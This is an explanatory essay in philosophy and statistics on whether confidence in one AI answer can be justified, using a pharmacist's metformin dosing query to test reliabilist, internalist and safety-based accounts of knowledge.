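# Whether confidence in a single AI output can be justified, or only the conditions for scrutinising it secured

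## What would it mean to be justified in believing one AI answer?

To be justified in believing one AI answer is to have good enough grounds for believing that particular output, such as a diagnosis, citation, classification or proof. Most evidence about AI describes how systems perform on average over many cases, and some philosophers and statisticians doubt that such evidence can support confidence in any one output. They think the achievable aim is to give people the records, access and explanations they need to test outputs for themselves. Others hold that a reliable process, adequate testing or a formal proof can support belief in a single output.

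Suppose a pharmacist is about to dispense metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, to a patient with kidney disease. The safe dose depends on how well the kidneys filter blood, which doctors express as the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). This patient's GFR is 38 millilitres per minute. The pharmacist asks an AI assistant for the maximum daily dose, and it answers 1000 mg.

The answer happens to be right. British product information for metformin, hosted by the medicines regulator MHRA, sets a maximum of 1000 mg for a GFR of 30 to 44 and 2000 mg for 45 to 59. *Use of metformin to treat diabetes now expanded* (2016), an announcement from the European Medicines Agency, rules the drug out below 30. It also reversed earlier advice against giving metformin to patients with moderately reduced kidney function, so "do not use" would once have been the standard answer for this patient. Errors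 are a real possibility here, since *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) described inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations from language models for patients with kidney impairment.

The pharmacist can believe the assistant's answer that 1000 mg is this patient's limit. She can act on it, using the figure to pass or query a prescription. And she can judge the assistant good in general, meaning that it usually answers questions of this kind correctly. She can do one of these without another. If the prescription is for 500 mg, she can pass it without settling whether the limit is 1000 mg or 2000 mg, since the dose is below both. If she has just read the figure in the product information, she can believe it while thinking the assistant poor. She can also think the assistant excellent and still doubt a figure that conflicts with her memory.

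The attitude behind much of this acting is what philosophers of trust call reliance, which Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe as the expectation that something will keep performing as expected. Trust adds something more, such as an expectation of goodwill or commitment, so a person whose trust fails can feel betrayed, while a driver whose car fails to start is only disappointed. People can rely even on someone they know to be careless. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) gives the case of a client who can still rely on a slapdash tax adviser because the adviser's boss regularly audits the work. The pharmacist could likewise rely on a mediocre assistant if a colleague checked every dose. Her behaviour alone would not reveal her grounds, since, as Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative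 AI*, a user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, or because the design of the interface encourages deference.

Judging how accurate a system is overall is different from judging one of its answers, as an experiment by Yorke (2026) shows. *Beyond accuracy* used eight set-ups of one language model, GPT-4o, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The set-ups were almost equally accurate, matching human coders' labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. Yet they disagreed with one another on 24.3% of the questions. A buyer comparing accuracy figures would have had little reason to prefer one set-up over another, but the choice would have decided the label for those questions.

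The size of that effect depends on the set-ups' modest accuracy. If every question has one right label, at least one set-up must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the share of disputed questions cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Eight set-ups that were each right 99.9% of the time could disagree on at most 0.8% of questions. Yorke's result is therefore good evidence that middling average accuracy leaves single outputs open to doubt, but much weaker evidence that very high accuracy does.

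### Warrant, justification and knowledge

Warrant is whatever makes a belief well enough supported for someone to hold it, whether or not the believer can state the support. Output-level warrant is warrant for believing one particular AI output, rather than for thinking the system good in general. Philosophers use the word "warrant" in different ways. Alvin Plantinga used it for the quality that, in sufficient degree, turns a true belief into knowledge. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) adapt the idea from beliefs to the recommendations of large language models (LLMs). They keep Plantinga's view that warrant comes in degrees and is distinct from truth, and they grade a recommendation by how far its support extends. A recommendation is "conditional" if it is supported in the situation as described but loses that support under some reasonable, more specific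 description. An answer of 2000 mg for "moderate kidney disease" could earn that grade at best, because it loses its support once the description includes a GFR of 38.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, philosophers still mostly regard justification as essential for knowledge, although they disagree about whether it means right belief or responsible belief. Knowledge also requires truth. If a pharmacist read a dosing limit in a table, and the number was a misprint that no careful reader could have spotted, she could be justified in believing it but would not know the limit. A lucky guess isn't knowledge either, because it is true but has no support.

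A person can also have a justification and fail to use it. Clayton Littlejohn's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, distinguishes having a justification for a belief from holding the belief on the right basis. A pharmacist who has read the correct table but believes the figure only because the assistant produced it has a justification that she does not base her belief on.

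The same entry sets out the dispute that divides most writers on AI outputs. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is internal to the thinker, which in the most common version means reasons she can reach by reflection. Externalists hold that outside facts can also matter, such as whether the process behind the belief usually produces true beliefs, and some think a good process is enough. Suppose two pharmacists have identical training, memories and screens, and both screens show "1000 mg". One uses an assistant that looks doses up in a well-kept database. The other uses an assistant that generates a plausible figure, which happens to be the same. Internalists have to say that the two are equally justified, while externalists can say that only the pharmacist with the database is.

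The best-known case against externalism comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to agree that the belief is unjustified, however reliable its source. Amia Srinivasan replies with a case that supports externalism. Nour leaves a pleasant dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she cannot say why. The host is racist, and Nour has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan holds that Nour's belief is justified and that she has knowledge. Other externalists partly concede BonJour's point and require some internal condition as well as a reliable process, which still counts as externalism.

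Another argument for internalism starts from blame. Nobody could fault a pharmacist for believing a normally excellent AI assistant that had been corrupted that morning without her knowledge, and internalists infer from such cases that her belief was justified. Externalists reply that she has an excuse, not a justification. That seems right for a workplace, where deciding whom to discipline is separate from deciding whether the dose had adequate support.

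A pharmacist who believed a superb chatbot with no idea of its quality would be close to Norman's position. Few professionals are in that position, because they usually know something about the vendor, past errors or published tests, and that knowledge is itself a reason they can reach by reflection. The dispute between internalists and externalists therefore matters less in practice than it first appears to, and it matters more whether a record over many cases, known to the user or not, supports the single answer at all. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, takes a stricter view, granting that language models can transmit information reliably but reserving knowledge for people who grasp the basis of a claim or consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources. Hila also warns that handing this work over to reliable machines erodes the habit of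 doing it.

### Epistemic opacity

People often doubt single outputs because nobody can follow how a computer reached them. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the standard definition of this epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Most simulations run too fast and involve too many steps for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

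Opacity on this definition is relative to a person and a time, and one relevant element that the pharmacist does not know is enough to produce it. The printed dosing table is also opaque to her if she does not know which studies and calculations the figure is based on.

Writers often explain the idea by contrast with a mathematical proof. Humphreys remarks only briefly on proofs, noting that one person may count a step as a relevant part of the justification while another finds it trivial enough to leave out. Durán (2025) goes further in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. He argues that mathematicians justify a result by surveying its proof, going through it until they know every step that matters, and that no such survey is feasible with algorithms. The contrast is useful, though the emphasis on surveying is Durán's rather than Humphreys's.

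A sceptic who argues that an opaque result is unwarranted because nobody can follow the steps that produced it must also assume that justification requires following those steps. Externalists reject that assumption. Humphreys noted a long-standing dispute over whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. In an earlier book, which Durán quotes, Humphreys concluded that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science".

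### Two positions

Some writers make scrutiny central because AI errors are uneven. A model may do one task well and fail at a similar one, with nothing in the wording to mark the change, so the user needs some way to assess the particular output she is given. Karnatak and colleagues argue that reliance on an output is warranted only if the system signals the limits of its competence, lets the user inspect and contest the basis of the output, and treats users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) assumes that engineers cannot eliminate failure, and proposes that AI agents supply an audit trail and state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. Neither work denies that reliance can be justified. Karnatak and colleagues presuppose accuracy and add conditions to it, so their argument gives little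 support to the claim that reliance on a single output can never be warranted.

The opposing position holds that facts about the process that produced an output can justify believing it. Its most developed version for algorithms is computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) states that a person is justified in believing a single output if and only if a reliable algorithm rendered it. Supporters can point out that professionals already rely on sources they don't inspect. A pharmacist does not audit the laboratory analyser behind the GFR, and when she checks a dose she relies on the dosing table. If people always had to scrutinise a source before believing it, they would also have to scrutinise the sources they used to do so.

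Durán calls transparency "internalist" because it involves looking inside the algorithm, whereas epistemologists use the word to mean internal to the believer. A justification can be internal in either sense without being internal in the other. A pharmacist who has read a sound validation study of an AI assistant has a reason she can access herself, even if she knows nothing about how the assistant works, so she could satisfy many internalists without any transparency.

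The contrast between justifying an output and securing scrutiny of it has no evident founding text. It draws on several literatures:

- the philosophy of computation, in which Humphreys and Durán write;
- work on trust, including Onora O'Neill's argument that trust is worth having only where it is well placed;
- statistics, which studies when results from a sample carry over to new cases;
- assurance, the engineering practice of assembling evidence that a system is fit for use, where Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone cannot supply very high confidence.

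These fields use terms differently. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), for example, ties epistemic justification to a model's reliability and treats contestability as separate, while Karnatak and colleagues count the ability to contest an output as part of what warrants relying on it. They also write that the earlier accounts of trustworthiness they survey do not take the relation between a user and a particular output as their main unit of analysis. That describes those accounts fairly, but Durán's condition already concerned one person and one output.

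### Three readings of the sceptical claim

The claim that output-level warrant is out of reach can mean at least three things, and they differ greatly in strength.

- The unchecked reading: a person who has only the output and general facts about the system lacks warrant for believing it.
- The advance-guarantee reading: nobody can guarantee, before the outputs arrive, that every one of them will be correct.
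- The after-checking reading: even a person who has tested the output lacks warrant for believing it.

If the unchecked reading covers all machines, it is false, because people are surely justified in believing a pocket calculator's answer to a multiplication without redoing it. Its defenders do better to restrict it to systems such as language models, whose errors are harder to predict. To refute the restricted version, a critic would have to argue that a good record on suitably similar cases supports the next answer, and give evidence that the system has such a record on questions like the pharmacist's. Pritchard argues that even high reliability is not enough for knowledge, because a belief based only on generative AI could too easily have been false.

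To refute the advance-guarantee reading, someone would need a method that guarantees every output in a stated class; a high average or a thousand answers that turned out correct would not be enough. Such a guarantee is easy to get for a narrow enough tool. A program that only converts a whole-number GFR between 30 and 89 into a maximum metformin dose has 60 possible inputs, and a tester can compare all 60 results with the official table before anyone uses it. This guarantees only that the program matches the table, not that the GFR was measured or typed correctly. No one can list in advance everything a pharmacist might type into a general assistant, so a guarantee there would need some other basis, such as a checker that blocks every answer lacking a valid proof.

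The after-checking reading is the weakest of the three. The pharmacist opens the product information, finds the row for a GFR of 30 to 44 and reads 1000 mg. If she is justified in believing the table, she is justified in believing what the assistant's answer states, because the content is the same. A sceptic may reply that her justification comes entirely from the table. That is true, but it concedes that she can be justified. Pritchard firmly opposes trusting generative AI but accepts that people can gain knowledge by using it together with independent support. The reading keeps some force where no independent check exists, as with many recommendations about hiring or strategy. Vardi and Sedoc designed their grades of warrant for these cases.

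Much of the sceptical claim's apparent force comes from confusing one reading, that there is no guarantee for every output, with another, that we are never justified in believing an output. A belief can be justified despite some risk of error, so the second reading does not follow from the first unless only a guarantee can justify belief. By that standard, the pharmacist would not be justified in believing the printed table either, since it might contain a misprint.

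## Does a good track record justify believing the next answer?

Philosophers who think a good track record can justify believing a new answer usually start from process reliabilism, a version of externalism that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right result. A reliable process can sometimes fail, and a single success does not make a process reliable.

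### From a reliable process to a justified belief

Durán and Formanek quote a coffee example that they credit to Goldman. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today and stays in the kitchen, tomorrow's espresso is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made today's by luck. They apply the same reasoning to the results of computer simulations.

The case for believing the next answer depends on how high the success rate is, so the comparison with a bad machine is weak support by itself. A machine that raised the chance of a good cup from 20% to 60% would pass that comparison, but few pharmacists would dispense a drug on a 60% chance that the dose was safe.

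Computational reliabilism is Durán and Formanek's adaptation of Goldman's theory. They replace his general "process" with a reliable computer simulation, and the belief in question is a belief about its results. Durán later extended the theory to machine learning. Applied to the pharmacist, the argument runs as follows:

1. The assistant is reliable, meaning that it answers correctly most of the time over some range of questions.
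2. It produced "1000 mg" in response to a question within that range.
3. The pharmacist is therefore justified in believing that 1000 mg is this patient's limit.

The conclusion depends on the reliabilist view of justification, so someone who rejects that view can accept both premises and still deny the conclusion. But internalists can accept a separate argument from probability. If the pharmacist knows that the assistant answers 98% of such questions correctly, and has no reason to think this question is easier or harder than the others, she has good reason to be about 98% confident in the answer.

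Goldman did not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek thought this failed to explain why scientists spend so much effort on testing. In their version, a researcher can rely on a simulation without following its steps, but she has to give reasons for calling a testing method reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, therefore describe the theory as a hybrid of externalism and internalism. The researcher's reasons will depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

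### Evidence that an algorithm is reliable

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification, which checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and validation, which checks that its results match the world closely enough for the intended use;
- robustness analysis, which examines whether differently built models give the same result;
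- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

They regard expert knowledge alone as rather weak evidence, and verification and validation as stronger, but they offer no scale for comparing them. If an assistant looks up doses in a database, a tester could verify it by checking that it returns the correct row for each GFR, and validate it by comparing its answers with the right doses for real patients.

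In *Beyond transparency*, Durán groups evidence of an algorithm's reliability into three types of "reliability indicator". The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy and tolerance of changed conditions. The second covers the scientific concepts and theories that developers build into the algorithm. The third is social and includes debate among researchers, replication and clinical trials.

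Durán uses a face classifier to argue that accuracy is not enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still judges the classifier unreliable, because it used only facial traits and no theory or concept of crime.

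That verdict seems right, but it fits awkwardly with Durán's definition of a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time. A classifier that classified 95% of people correctly would meet that part of the definition. The best way to reconcile the two is to treat the missing theory as a reason to doubt that the classifier would be as accurate for people outside Wu and Zhang's collection. On this reading, the indicators are evidence about future success, and a good score on one test is only part of that evidence.

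A vendor's accuracy figure also leaves out the user. Schmidt and Blatt argue that a person and a computer form a belief together, so reliability belongs to the combination. In their example, a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to beliefs that are reliable in one person but not in another. A pharmacist who notices implausible doses may be right more often than the assistant's score suggests, and one who mistakes a maximum dose for a recommended dose may be right less often. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users need certifiers, independent bodies that receive information about a system's design and also assess how people use it.

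### Which record counts?

The pharmacist's question belongs to several classes at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant has these success rates:

| Class of question | Correct answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| All questions | 97% |
| Medical questions | 92% |
| Rare dosing questions, such as those about patients with kidney disease | 70% |

All three figures could be accurate, and each describes a class that contains her question. But 97% would be a good reason to believe the answer, while 70% would be a good reason to check it. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any one case of forming a belief is an instance of many types of process, which differ in reliability. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they choose which group of cases to calculate a success rate from, and they call it the reference class problem.

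Choosing the narrowest class would make reliability the same thing as truth, because that class contains only this question and its success rate is either 100% or 0%. Every true belief would then count as justified. The philosopher Jack Lyons gives the example of someone who adds two numbers when asked to multiply them. The method works for 2 × 2, so "adding when both numbers are 2" is a perfectly reliable way to multiply. But few people would say that someone who confuses the two operations is justified in believing the result.

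Narrow classes also contain few cases. If the 70% came from 14 correct answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 46% to 88%. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough cases to be informative. Here the pharmacist should give more weight to the 70% than to the general score of 97%, because even the top of the interval is well below 97%.

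The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that reliability has to be measured over a limited range of inputs rather than all possible ones. An image classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and fail on meaningless static, or on a fire truck lying on its side. Almost every such classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs, yet people can surely gain justified beliefs by using a good one on ordinary photographs.

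Buijsman rejects describing the process more precisely, as "believing this classifier about upright vehicles". A user who accepts whatever appears on the screen goes through the same mental process whichever picture the classifier received, so all these cases belong to one type under most theories of how to sort mental processes. A theory that splits the type by every factor affecting accuracy ends up with types as narrow as "adding when both numbers are 2".

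Buijsman's own proposal keeps the process broad but restricts the cases used to measure its success. The main restriction is based on the content of the belief. If a classifier labels an object a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it gives the label "hammer" and those in which "hammer" would have been correct but it gave another label. The cases must also involve inputs similar to the actual one, with only plausible changes. The system must succeed across this range for some reason other than luck, for instance because developers trained it on such cases. He leaves a full account of luck to later work.

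Under this proposal, the pharmacist can set aside the 97% and the 92% and look at how the assistant does on maximum doses for similar patients. The proposal leaves open how similar they must be, and that choice can determine how reliable the assistant appears. An assistant that answers "1000 mg" for every patient with reduced kidney function would be right for every whole-number GFR within 5 points of this patient's 38. Within 10 points, from 28 to 48, it would be right for 15 of the 21 values, or 71%. Buijsman says that the range should be neither too wide nor too narrow, but gives no method for choosing it. In this example, a tester can solve the problem by including GFRs on both sides of 30 and 45, where the correct advice changes, because an assistant that ignores the GFR will make errors there.

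The sceptical claim that confidence in a single unchecked answer from a language model cannot be justified is therefore too strong. It fails when someone has tested the model on enough similar questions and found a high success rate. It is much more plausible when the user has only a general score, which is often all that a vendor publishes.

### Instruments, experts and neural networks

Most current AI is built with deep learning, a method of training many-layered neural networks. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that these networks can't be treated as just another uninspected source, like the laboratory analyser behind the GFR. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on them, but thinks that a record of correct answers can't justify this by itself, and that the justification differs from the kind people have for relying on instruments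 or experts.

Developers usually test a network on data that they held back during training. Networks with equal scores on such a test can behave very differently in use, because they can reach the same score by learning different patterns. In many fields, each kind of unusual event is rare, but together they are fairly common, so even a large test will miss many kinds. And because nobody can extract general rules from the network, nobody can predict where it will fail.

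A physical process connects a mercury thermometer's reading to the temperature. Mercury expands when heated whether or not the user understands why, and seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes successfully without knowing how lenses magnify. Other instruments, including computer simulations, depend on mathematical principles that people know and can assess. Duede argues that a neural network has neither kind of support, because no physical process connects its output to the thing it describes, and nobody knows which general principles its calculation follows, if any.

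The comparison with experts fails for a related reason. A physicist can accept a theorem by relying on the mathematician's reputation and on peer review, but this is reasonable only because someone can examine the proof. Duede argues that even if a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them this way.

Duede's argument is strongest when the record comes from a different setting from the one in which people use the system. Systems with equally good test scores may behave differently in use, but this worry is much weaker if a hospital has logged and checked all the assistant's answers to its own pharmacists for a year, because it has then measured behaviour in use. Rare questions remain a problem, and the record may stop applying when the developer updates the model. Duede's doubts also barely apply to a tool that only retrieves doses from a database, since people can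 read and test the rules it follows.

### Rare but serious errors

A success rate gives every error the same weight. In a 2020 talk that Durán quotes, Humphreys objected that the severity of errors matters as well as their number. He described some errors as statistically insignificant but serious, meaning that they are too few to change the success rate noticeably but grave enough to undermine confidence in the algorithm. In his view, an algorithm that makes such an error no longer provides a basis for knowledge.

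Durán illustrates the objection with a forensic program that identifies suspects from images of their faces. The program has an excellent record but then names an innocent person. The harm may be limited if investigators also have DNA evidence. Without it, they would rely more on the program's output, and the error could help convict that person.

Durán's other example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software failed when converting a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. Durán presents the loss as a rare, serious error in a system with a good record, but it better illustrates the reference class problem. Successes at lower velocities were weak evidence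 of what would happen at higher ones, and the conversion would presumably have failed on every flight with that trajectory. The forensic case is a clearer test of Humphreys's objection, because there the program fails on the kind of case it has a good record on.

In reply, Durán asks what went wrong with the evidence for the algorithm's reliability, and proposes a different response to each kind of failure.

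- **Random faults.** Users run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, the fault is probably systematic. Otherwise they can put it down to bad luck and continue to regard the algorithm as reliable.
- **Changed conditions.** A face-recognition program may fail when people start wearing surgical masks. Users suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the old conditions return or developers adapt it.
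- **Wrong indicators.** Users may keep relying on an indicator, such as facial traits in the criminal classifier, only until a better one undermines it.
- **Missing indicators.** The NarxCare system wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán gives the relevant community the task of finding such gaps through debate and checking, with the power to override earlier judgements.

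Durán does not expect these responses to deal with every serious error. But he thinks Humphreys asks for more than any theory of justification can provide when he withdraws confidence after a single error.

Most of this reply defends the algorithm's reliability but does not justify believing a single output. The test for random faults begins after someone has discovered an error, and is used to decide whether the algorithm is still reliable. Learning that the error was bad luck does not help the innocent suspect. Users could also run the program twice before they know the truth, and different results would be a warning. But matching results would not show that the answer is correct, since a systematic error would appear in both runs.

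Two parts of the reply do help with single outputs. An operator who can see that a traveller is wearing a mask has a reason to distrust that particular match. Durán also recommends checking Kathryn's medical history, though he reserves such checks for critical cases because checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. He argues against transparency as the way to justify outputs, but he accepts that a reliable algorithm's most consequential outputs may need individual scrutiny.

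Schmidt and Blatt account for severity by requiring a higher success rate for a process to count as reliable when more is at stake. In a well-known example they use, a person remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. We might say that she knows the bank will be open tomorrow if missing a deposit would mean only a small fine, but that she needs to check first if it would be disastrous. Other philosophers hold that the stakes affect only what she should do. That view seems to fit the pharmacist better, because her evidence for the 1000 mg limit is the same whether the prescription is for 500 mg or 2000 mg. The larger prescription gives her more reason to check before acting on that evidence.

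### What an average can justify

Average results can be very good evidence for adopting a system. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without AI. The AI-supported method produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference was not statistically significant. Because the trial assigned women to the two methods at random, differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result.

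The 80.5% figure is the share of cancers that screening found. The chance that one woman's result is correct also depends on how common cancer is and how often screening raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 7 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and that 15 of the others get a false alarm. Screening would find between five and six of the seven cancers. Only about 27% of the women called back would have cancer, while about 1 in 700 all-clears would be wrong. The same record would therefore give a woman strong grounds for believing an all-clear, but would justify treating a recall only as a reason for further tests.

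Even these figures are averages over women who differ from one another. Dense breast tissue, for example, can hide tumours, so an all-clear may be less reliable for women who have it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, warn that a gain in overall accuracy can conceal failures in particular groups. A guarantee that holds for each case given its features, which statisticians call conditional coverage, is much harder to obtain than one that holds on average.

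Ferrario and colleagues study teams of people and AI systems that do better than either would alone. They treat past success of this kind as evidence that the team is a reliable process, and think it can help to justify the team's outputs. But they say their claims about reliability concern the process, not any single use of it. They also note that measuring team performance requires the correct answers, which nobody has when making the decision. If a radiologist and the AI disagree about a scan, she cannot determine from the team's past success whether to believe her own reading or the AI's.

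Another objection is that reliability can justify believing an output but is not always enough to justify acting on it. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) compare a bird-classifying algorithm to an expert birdwatcher who recognises a species without being able to explain fully how. They argue that if the algorithm is reliable, people can be justified in believing its outputs even though nobody can see how it works. But they think that decisions with serious consequences for other people also need moral justification, which requires that the people affected can contest the decision and that someone is accountable for it.

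Smart and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending. A prisoner cannot give the program new information or explain extenuating circumstances. The program may estimate how many of 10,000 similar prisoners will be re-arrested, but it cannot explain why a particular prisoner would be. Smart and colleagues recommend surrounding such systems with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper", so that people can challenge outputs and hold someone responsible for them.

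This objection does not show that confidence in a single output is unjustified, since a judge could be justified in believing a risk estimate and still act wrongly by refusing to hear the prisoner. It is also a weaker reason to reject opaque algorithms than it might seem, because a court can hear new evidence and overrule a score without knowing how the program produced it, provided that the judge has the authority and the time to do so. Smart and colleagues' argument does, however, rule out treating a high success rate as a reason to skip the hearing.

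## Can someone know a thing just because a reliable AI said it?

An AI's high success rate on similar questions can justify the pharmacist's confidence that 1000 mg is the limit, though knowing this may take more. Pritchard grants that generative AI is highly likely to be accurate but still denies that anyone can gain knowledge simply by trusting it.

### Pritchard's argument

The argument turns on a property that philosophers call safety, which has nothing to do with AI safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Pritchard himself as the foremost defenders of the view that knowledge requires safety. Pritchard reasons as follows:

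1. It is appropriate to trust a source of information only if the source is safe, meaning that it could not easily be in error.
2. A person knows something only if her belief is safe.
3. A source can be highly reliable without being safe.
4. Generative AI is reliable but unsafe.
5. Generative AI is therefore untrustworthy, and trusting it is not a way to gain knowledge.

Pritchard separates reliability from safety by imagining a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He thinks nobody should trust it, because it could so easily fail. In his view, parachutes have a reserve canopy so that a jumper could not easily end up without a working one.

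Pritchard's other example is a ticket in a national lottery. Someone who believes her ticket has lost just because the odds are so long is almost certain to be right. Pritchard holds that she does not know it, since her belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. She can know it if she reads the result in a respected newspaper, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

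The newspaper's advantage over the odds cannot be a lower error rate. Suppose that one ticket in 10 million wins and the newspaper misprints one result in 100,000. Someone who believes the printed numbers would then be wrong 100 times as often as someone who concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost. Yet the newspaper reader seems to know the winning numbers, while the ticket-holder does not seem to know that she has lost.

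Pritchard addresses the sceptical claim only as it applies to users who don't check the AI's answers. He thinks a user who checks them independently can make her belief safe and so gain knowledge.

### Do trust and knowledge require safety?

The parachute is a poor test of whether trust requires safety, because a 1% chance of death is intolerable whatever its cause. A second batch might contain 99 flawless parachutes for every one that cannot open. A flawless one could not easily fail, but a jumper who picks at random from this batch faces the same 1% risk as before and has no reason to feel better about it. Pritchard could reply that the jumper might easily have picked the bad parachute. But then the 1% risk is what makes the jump unsafe, and safety adds nothing to reliability. The reserve canopy doesn't separate safety from reliability either. If each canopy fails independently on 1% of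 jumps, both fail on one jump in 10,000, so the reserve makes the equipment more reliable as well as safer.

Near-failures matter as evidence. A canopy that barely opens in dry weather may often fail in damp weather, so anyone who learns of the flaw should doubt that the 99% rate will hold in new conditions.

Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, rejects the safety condition altogether. He distinguishes a belief that is safely true from a believer who is safe from error, and argues that only being safe from error serves a recognisable interest. That seems right about the pharmacist, who wants correct answers to whatever she asks. It is hard to see what more she gains if a correct answer would also have been correct in slightly different circumstances.

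The lottery case is better evidence that knowledge requires safety. Most people would hesitate to say they know a ticket has lost before they hear the result, even when nothing is at stake, and the safety condition explains why. Pritchard adds that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket because of the odds, but that reaction proves little, since tearing up a ticket gains nothing and throws away a chance of a fortune.

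Even if the ticket-holder doesn't know that she has lost, she is surely justified in being almost certain of it, and in not spending the prize. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that accurate AI can justify beliefs without giving knowledge, but thinks this is not enough for trust, because people should believe only what they know. On that principle, the ticket-holder may be extremely confident that she has lost, but should not believe it outright. Anyone who rejects the principle can accept Pritchard's account of knowledge and still have warrant for believing a single unchecked answer.

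### Reliability without safety

Medical examples are closer to AI than the lottery is. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 98% of the time. Its verdict on a healthy patient is still unsafe, because it would have given the same verdict if she had been ill. Vandenburgh uses a disease like this to argue that background statistics can guarantee a program's reliability even when its outputs have little connection with the facts.

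His main example draws on work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) on detecting Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and the model partly learned to tell the collections apart, using features such as the space above a patient's shoulders. When DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images, the model did worse. Even a correct diagnosis from such a model might have been wrong if the patient had stood a few centimetres to one side.

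However, using an irrelevant feature does not always make an output unsafe. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. Since *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, the program is never wrong, even though it uses *y* every time.

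Pritchard is therefore right that reliability does not ensure safety. These cases also suggest a way to test for safety, by changing the relevant fact and seeing whether the output changes with it. A tester could raise the patient's GFR from 38 to 48 and check that the assistant's answer rises from 1000 mg to 2000 mg.

### One answer or the whole source?

Pritchard calls generative AI unsafe as a source, but a source that is often wrong can still give some answers that could hardly have been wrong. A leading chatbot will say that Paris is the capital of France however the user words the question, and that answer is no less safe if the chatbot might invent a court case in another conversation. The metformin limit is a harder case because, although official documents repeat it, older texts contain the advice that regulators have since reversed.

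The safety of a belief should not be judged from one answer alone. Suppose a chatbot correctly guesses that 7,919 is a prime number. Because this is a necessary truth, the belief could not have been false. If we considered only that belief, any lucky guess in arithmetic would count as safe. Defenders of the safety condition therefore also consider other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced, such as the false belief that 7,917 is prime.

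This brings back the generality problem, because whether a belief is safe depends on which other answers count. If every answer the chatbot might give counts, its invented court case makes the belief about Paris unsafe, which is hard to accept. It is better to count only answers to similar questions. Pritchard could object that a user who believes everything the chatbot says is using the same method for Paris and the court case. That may be true, but a user who trusts the chatbot only on well-known facts has a more selective method, and her belief about Paris can be safe.

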